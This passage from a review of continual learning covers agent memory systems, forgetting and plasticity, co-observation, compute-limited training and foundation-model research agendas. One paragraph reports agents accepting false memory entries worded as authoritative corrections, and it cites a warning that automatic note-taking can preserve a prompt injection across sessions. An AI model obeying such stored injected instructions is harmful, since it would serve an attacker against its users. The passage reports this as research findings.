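| Graphiti | 58.9 | 66.1 | 62.5 |
| LangMem | 63.4 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Cognee | 75.0 | 88.4 | 81.7 |
| A-MEM | 91.1 | 85.7 | 88.4 |

Systems that were more stable were mostly also more plastic, so the quality of the design mattered more than any trade-off. Cognee was more stable than A-MEM and less plastic, but its lead in stability was three questions out of 112. The contrast between Graphiti and LangMem is clearer. Their overall scores were statistically indistinguishable, but Graphiti answered 96% of questions about earlier values correctly and 66% of those about current values, compared with 68% and 80% for LangMem.

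All six systems had trouble remembering where information came from, which a model often needs to know to settle a conflict. A model that read the full histories answered 66% of the questions about sources and disputed claims. With Mem0's stored entries, the same model answered 18%. Ding and Wu checked the errors by hand and found that Mem0 had not kept the necessary information in 20 cases, compared with 2 for A-MEM, which preserves more of the original text.

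Old entries can also keep an agent from following new ones. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, built 50 travel-planning cases in which a valid update had replaced an earlier preference. The software retrieved three entries by matching words. Agents followed the update in 84% of cases with no added entries and in 82% with eight unrelated ones. Adding eight repetitions of the old history lowered this to 50%, and adding eight conflicting entries on the same point lowered it to 34%.

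With the conflicting entries, the search included the update among its three results in only 34% of cases, but the agent followed the update whenever it was retrieved, so the failures came from the search. The repeated entries made the agents no better at ignoring temporary exceptions, so the lost plasticity brought no gain in stability. When the software searched by meaning instead of by words, conflicting entries reduced both plasticity and stability. Deleting outdated entries would make room for the update, but the system could no longer report the old preference.

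Trust poses a similar problem. In a related test by Ding, Li and colleagues, agents using word search accepted a false entry in 2% of cases when it was only recent, but in 26% when it was worded as an authoritative correction. An agent that readily accepts such wording will learn real corrections quickly but will also be easier to deceive. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) warns that automatic note-taking can preserve a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in text the model reads) after the session ends.

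A wrong note is easier to find and delete than a change spread across billions of weights. Deletion is often incomplete, though, because summaries and embeddings derived from the note may remain, as the survey *Always-On Agents* points out. A saved skill can also become wrong without anyone editing it, for instance if it books rooms through a website that later changes. The survey cites an experiment in which a model repeatedly condensed an agent's notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually the agent did worse than it would have with no memory.

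### How developers keep models current

Developers still change the weights, but mostly between releases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation says the model's training data ends in January 2026, and lists its release date as 9 June 2026 and its earliest retirement date as 9 June 2027. The model was about five months out of date at release and will be at least 17 months out of date at retirement. Its successor, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September with knowledge up to June, according to CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*. Fable 5.2 has since followed.

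Between weight updates, a model has to rely on its context and notes for anything its weights lack. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work using its own notes. Its context window holds one million tokens, so tasks longer than that depend on notes or summaries of earlier work.

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such releases affect other companies. Developers may train a new version from the old weights, or start again and reuse only the data and training methods. Companies then fine-tune general models for fields such as medicine or law, and again for particular products. When the general model changes, this work may not carry over. A company can keep the old model and be limited by its general abilities, or move to the new one and pay to rebuild the specialised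 skills. This is a stability-plasticity problem for the company even if no single model forgets anything. A store of plain text is easier to keep through such a change because a different model can read it, whereas a LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained with.

### Does a deployed model need new weights?

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an agent can keep learning without continuous weight updates by storing its experience externally and using feedback from its tasks to improve how it stores and retrieves that experience. *Always-On Agents* cites some supporting evidence from a benchmark in which external memory did better than weight updates, which caused more forgetting as interactions grew longer.

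Elaborate memory systems may not be necessary either. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve over six sequences of related tasks. In June 2026, models that simply learned from their context ranked first and second out of twelve. Their average rewards were 0.196 and 0.189, only slightly higher than the 0.185 of the coding agent in third place.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* takes the opposite position, arguing that an agent starts every session from the same weights however many notes it collects, so it is no more capable than before without them. The paper also argues that if a model can learn only a limited amount from context, an agent that relies on retrieval will need more examples to master skills that combine simpler ones. Jiang and colleagues likewise hold that industrial models must be updated continually, and point out that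 specialised models often beat general ones on benchmarks in their field. That comparison supports further training, but doesn't show that it has to happen after every conversation.

A team's meeting time is better stored in external memory, because it concerns only that team, may change again and should be easy to delete. The case for changing the weights is stronger for a skill that a model needs in most of its work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for rereading text from the cache. Rereading a 500,000-token manual would therefore cost 10 cents per request, or $100 a day for a thousand daily requests, and the model might still apply the manual badly. Training has a large initial cost but does not make each request longer.

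The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a developer can collect experience as text, check it, and use it to train the next release. Google's sleep framework would move new knowledge into the weights much sooner. The model would gain new skills faster, but developers would have less time to find errors while they are still in text that someone can delete.

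## What the two-term framing leaves out

Researchers usually judge a system by how much it keeps and how well it can still learn, whether it stores new knowledge in notes or in its weights. Recent experiments with image classifiers contradict many researchers' assumption that a learner with no forgetting and no loss of plasticity would match joint training.

### Seeing the data together

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* that joint training has a further advantage, which they call co-observation, because the network sees all the data during the same period of training. If one set of photographs shows cows only on grass and a later set shows them only on sand, a network that trains on the sets separately can rely on the background colour each time. It may then fail on a cow in snow, even if it remembers both shortcuts perfectly, because it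 never learned the animal's shape. Joint training favours the shape because that one feature works for all the photographs.

In their main experiments, the researchers divided image collections at random into four chunks, so no chunk differed systematically from the others. They compared four learners:

- Plain training took the chunks in order.
- The ensemble did the same, but the researchers saved a copy of the backbone after each chunk and then used the features of all four copies together, so that it lost nothing.
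- Incremental joint training continued with one network on all the data so far.
- Offline joint training started from random weights with all the data.

They then froze every backbone and trained a new head on the full dataset. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent. Barlow Twins and I-JEPA are methods that learn features without labels.

| Data and method | Plain | Ensemble | Incremental joint | Offline joint |
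|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 64.6 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet-100, with labels | 78.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 53.8 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 69.4 |

Hess and colleagues attribute the difference between plain training and the ensemble (5.8 points on CIFAR-100) to forgetting, and the difference between the two kinds of joint training (0.9 points) to loss of plasticity. The remaining 3.9 points, between the ensemble and incremental joint training, are their estimate of the co-observation effect. The ensemble fell short of incremental joint training even though it had four times as many features. On ImageNet-100 with labels, the gap persisted when the researchers used 8 or 12 chunks.

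Replay puts old and new images in the same batch, so it may restore some co-observation as well as prevent forgetting. On ImageNet-100 with labels, replay matched the ensemble when it stored 6,250 images from each earlier chunk. With 12,500 it reached 81.3%, closing about a third of the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training. The paper says replay closes half the gap, but its figures give 14% to 60%, depending on the training method. Distillation, which uses no old images, reached 79.9%.

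One objection is that the ensemble is an imperfect learner. It saves old features, but each new copy comes from a network that was forgetting as it trained and so could not build on everything learned before. Hess and colleagues tried an ensemble of networks trained with distillation, which forget less, and it did little or no better than the original ensemble. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because distillation does not fully prevent forgetting.

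The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Intransigence compares a continual learner with a jointly trained one, so the missing 3.9 points would count as a failure to learn. They fall outside stability and plasticity only if plasticity means the ability to learn from whatever data is present. Hess and colleagues did not test language models, but they expect co-observation to matter more in continual pretraining than in light fine-tuning, where forgetting probably outweighs it.

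### When remembering helps learning

In *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that better retention often accompanies better learning of new tasks, whereas the word "trade-off" suggests that a network gives up some new learning for everything it retains. They trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks with several methods, including plain fine-tuning, replay and training on all the data so far. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the backbone, trained a temporary head on a few images per class from that task, and measured its accuracy.

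Networks that had forgotten less usually did better on this test. Chen and colleagues report 33 rank correlations between retention and accuracy on the next task, where 1 would mean that the networks ranked in the same order on both measures. All 33 were positive, and 26 were above 0.5. The highest, 0.92, was on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. The lowest, 0.16, was for pretrained networks on a different split of the same images and could easily be due to chance.

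Earlier studies had found a trade-off, but they measured accuracy after full training on the new task. A penalty such as EWC restrains the network during that training and can lower its accuracy even if its features suit the task well. The negative correlation that Kim and colleagues reported inside language-model backbones is also compatible with the new result, because they measured plasticity as improvement during training, and a model whose features already suit a task has less room to improve.

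A simple calculation shows when old and new learning support each other. Suppose two tasks each require an estimate of some quantity, and each provides ten noisy measurements with variance σ². A learner that uses only one task's data has an expected squared error of σ²/10. If the quantity is the same in both tasks, a learner that keeps the first ten measurements and adds the second ten halves this to σ²/20, on the old task as well as the new one. If the two quantities differ by d, the combined average is wrong by d/2 for each task, and the expected squared error becomes

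σ²/20 + d²/4

Sharing an estimate helps both tasks as long as the difference between them, d, is below about 0.45σ. Beyond that, sharing harms both, and the learner needs separate estimates. Retention and new learning can therefore improve together when tasks share enough structure, and sharing helps over a wider range of differences when data is noisy or scarce.

Chen and colleagues' correlations don't prove that retention caused the better transfer. The two methods that generally forgot least also trained on all the earlier data, so seeing old and new data together could have improved their features even if retention made no difference. The researchers attribute the better transfer to more varied features in networks that forget less, but the evidence for this is uneven. On ImageNet split into 100 tasks, their diversity score was 306 for the least forgetful method and 272 for plain fine-tuning.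 On CIFAR-100, networks trained from scratch with two methods scored 226 and 224, a difference well within the variation between runs, although one method forgot about eight times as much as the other.

For pretrained models, the usual forgetting score is incomplete because it leaves out what the network learned in pretraining. In one study, the method that transferred best did not have the least forgetting on the task sequence, but it had kept more of what the network learned from ImageNet. This method trained the new head before the rest of the network.

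### Computation as the limit

Most continual learning benchmarks restrict how much old data a method may store, but storage is cheap. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) estimates that storing one large image benchmark costs at most 6 cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100. The paper therefore lets every method store all the data and limits the training instead.

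In one test, a network pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet images received another 1.2 million in 20 steps. At each step it could make up to 400 updates, each using 1,500 images. Methods that needed more computation per update got fewer updates, and distillation got 267. The baseline trained on images drawn from memory, with equal numbers from each class.

No method consistently beat this baseline. When the new images arrived in random order, the baseline averaged 55.9% and the best-performing kind of distillation 54.9%. On photographs of landmarks in the order people had uploaded them, the averages were 35.7% and 26.4%. Distillation trailed by 11.4 points on the landmarks with 40 updates per step but by only 3.9 points with 400, so much of its disadvantage came from the limited computing budget. The budget does not explain every failure, because corrections to the network's last layer needed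 almost no extra computation and also brought no consistent improvement.

Limited computation can create a stability-plasticity trade-off even when all the data is available. By the last step of the ImageNet test, the memory held 2.4 million images, of which 60,000 were new. The compute budget allowed the network to process 600,000 images in that step. If it drew them uniformly, about 15,000 would be new, so at least three quarters of the new images would never appear. Drawing more new images would leave less training for the old ones.

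Forgetting still mattered in the experiment, since networks trained only on the newest images completely forgot the original ImageNet classes. The successful baseline was itself a form of replay. The results are therefore evidence against elaborate additions to replay when storage is plentiful, but they have little bearing on cases where privacy rules prevent a developer from keeping the data.

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing separate scores for forgetting and plasticity with a single objective, which is to maximise an agent's average reward over an indefinitely long life, subject to a limit on computation at each step. An agent with unlimited computation and memory could avoid both forgetting and loss of plasticity by retraining from scratch after every observation. When its resources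 are limited, it should forget some things, including some it will need again.

Their example is an agent that predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A network too small for both may do better by relearning each pattern when its season arrives, much as people relearn how to fill in tax forms every year.

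Whether forgetting is the better policy depends on how long each season lasts. As an invented example, suppose one small network stores rough versions of both seasonal patterns and scores 0.90 all year. Another stores only the current season's pattern, scoring 0.50 for the ten days it needs to relearn the pattern and 0.97 afterwards. With 180-day seasons, the second network averages 0.944, so forgetting is better. With 20-day seasons, it averages only 0.735. The two policies are equal at about 67 days. A test on the previous season's pattern would show severe forgetting in the second network at any season length.

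Kumar and colleagues point out that average reward can't distinguish two agents that differ only in the first 10,000 steps, because no finite period affects an infinite average. They suspect that this matters less for agents that must keep learning. A designer also has to predict which knowledge the agent will need again, and the agent will retain a skill for rare emergencies only if the reward for using it is large enough. The dilemma remains under this approach, and the researchers derive a formal version of it from the limit on how much information an agent can hold.

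### What ought to persist

A learner with enough capacity to store everything may still not know what to keep. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anand and Precup showing that this difficulty arises even without a neural network. Suppose an agent keeps a table of how much reward each action brings, and the entry for turning left at a junction is 1. The reward then moves to the right-hand path. If the agent lowers the entry to 0, it predicts correctly for now but loses the old value. This is a mistake if the reward alternates between the paths, but correct if the reward has moved for good. Having a separate entry for each action doesn't help the agent determine which is happening.

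Anand and Precup's design adds two estimates. One changes slowly and captures what is common across situations, while the other learns quickly and fades. If the reward on the left alternates between equal periods at 1 and 0, the slow estimate can settle near 0.5 while the fast one supplies the difference from the current reward. The design is a rule about what should persist, and it works to the extent that the past average helps predict the future.

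Meinert and colleagues also distinguish several reasons why performance on an old problem may fall. Training may have damaged a useful ability, the agent may have dropped something of little value to save space, or it may still have the ability but be unable to tell when to use it. Backward transfer counts all of these as forgetting.

They argue more broadly that avoiding forgetting and preserving plasticity is "necessary but not sufficient" for lifelong learning. They list ten desirable properties of a long-lived agent. Besides stability and plasticity, these include working within fixed resources, actively seeking information, connecting actions with much later results, and planning. They call achieving all ten an integration problem because a solution for one property can make another worse. For example, adding a head for every task protects old skills but uses up fixed resources. They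 know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten properties.

The paper presents its list as opinion and says that an agent might learn continually without meeting every item, and that meeting all ten would not prove that it does. A defender of the older framing can also reply that no measure of retention could determine what is worth retaining, because that depends on what the system is for.

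### Plasticity as influence

A more exact definition of plasticity does not settle what should persist either. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions:

P = max over environments in a chosen set of I(O → A)

O is a sequence of observations and A is a sequence of actions. I is the sum, over all the actions, of the bits of uncertainty about each action that the observations remove, beyond what the agent's past actions and any observations before the chosen period already reveal.

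An agent that watches fair coin tosses and repeats each result as its next action has a plasticity of 1 bit per action, the maximum for a choice between two actions. It needs to remember only the last toss. An agent that always answers "heads" has zero plasticity, as does one that tosses its own coin to choose each answer. An agent can therefore have high plasticity in this sense just by following noise.

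The definition concerns behaviour, so a language model with fixed weights can have plasticity if its answers depend on the prompt, as they do. Abel and colleagues also mention variants that measure the influence on an agent's internal parameters instead, and under those the same model would have no plasticity.

Their definition also has the strange consequence that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, even one learning its way through a maze, because its past actions already determine everything it will observe. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that a version based on the agent's limited memory would avoid it.

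The paper's main result concerns empowerment, an agent's influence on what it will observe. Agent and environment play symmetrical roles in the mathematics, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the reverse. Over the same period, the agent's two quantities also obey

plasticity + empowerment ≤ m

where m depends on the length of the period and the number of possible observations and actions. The agent that copies coin tosses has no influence on the coin. Plasticity here competes with control over the environment, which is different from competing with memory. Abel and colleagues believe that their approach also allows a natural definition of stability, but they leave it for later work.

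### Why the two terms remain useful

Forgetting and loss of plasticity do occur separately. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot what it had learned, while the networks of Dohare and colleagues became worse at learning new tasks. A single measure such as average reward would fall in both cases, so the drop would not help researchers choose between replay and resetting inactive units.

The results that revealed the co-observation effect also show that forgetting and loss of plasticity explain most of the gap between plain and offline joint training. Together they account for 59% to 82% of it in the four rows of Hess and colleagues' table, and the co-observation effect accounts for the substantial remainder.

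Measuring both stability and plasticity also exposes methods that do well by not learning, such as the frozen backbone that beat most of its competitors in Kim and Han's comparison. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment that tested both properties in a replay method called CLEAR. As the agent cycled through several tasks, the experimenters introduced an unfamiliar one at later and later points. The agent kept its earlier skills and learned the new task about as quickly each time. The test covered only a small family of tasks and did not check whether the agent could revise behaviour that had become wrong.

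### An agenda for foundation models

*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello et al., 2025) proposes shifting attention from single networks to systems of many models. Foundation models are large, broadly pretrained models, such as large language models, that developers adapt to many uses. The paper recommends three lines of research. Continual pretraining would keep a model's general knowledge current, and continual fine-tuning would adapt it to particular fields and users. The paper considers the third, continual compositionality and orchestration, the most promising. A coordinating program would select specialised models and tools for each request, combine their results, and change the combination as needs change.

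A model with fixed weights forgets nothing, but it still becomes less accurate as the world changes. Bell and colleagues call this time-shift forgetting, and better retention cannot solve it. They argue that retraining is too slow when a new tool or regulation requires a response within minutes, whereas their proposed coordinator could replace one module without changing the others. They also want continual pretraining to support selective forgetting, the deliberate removal of private, outdated or harmful material.

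Part of their case is out of date. In mid-2025 they argued that larger models brought diminishing returns, and cited benchmarks on which people still far outperformed models. Single models have improved greatly since then. Their priorities are also partly practical, since the researchers leave continual pretraining mainly to companies with enough data and computing power and urge academics to concentrate on orchestration.

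The agenda keeps the old pair of goals in a different form. It calls for rapid adaptation, so that a system can use a new component, and consolidation, so that it can reuse combinations that worked. The routing problem also returns, because the coordinator has to learn which module suits which request. Bell and colleagues cite early evidence that expert layers in existing models specialise in superficial features, such as particular tokens, rather than meaning. They also warn that one module's errors can spread to the others. If a request passes through five modules that are each right 95% of the time, and nothing catches their mistakes, the final answer will be right only about 77% of the time.
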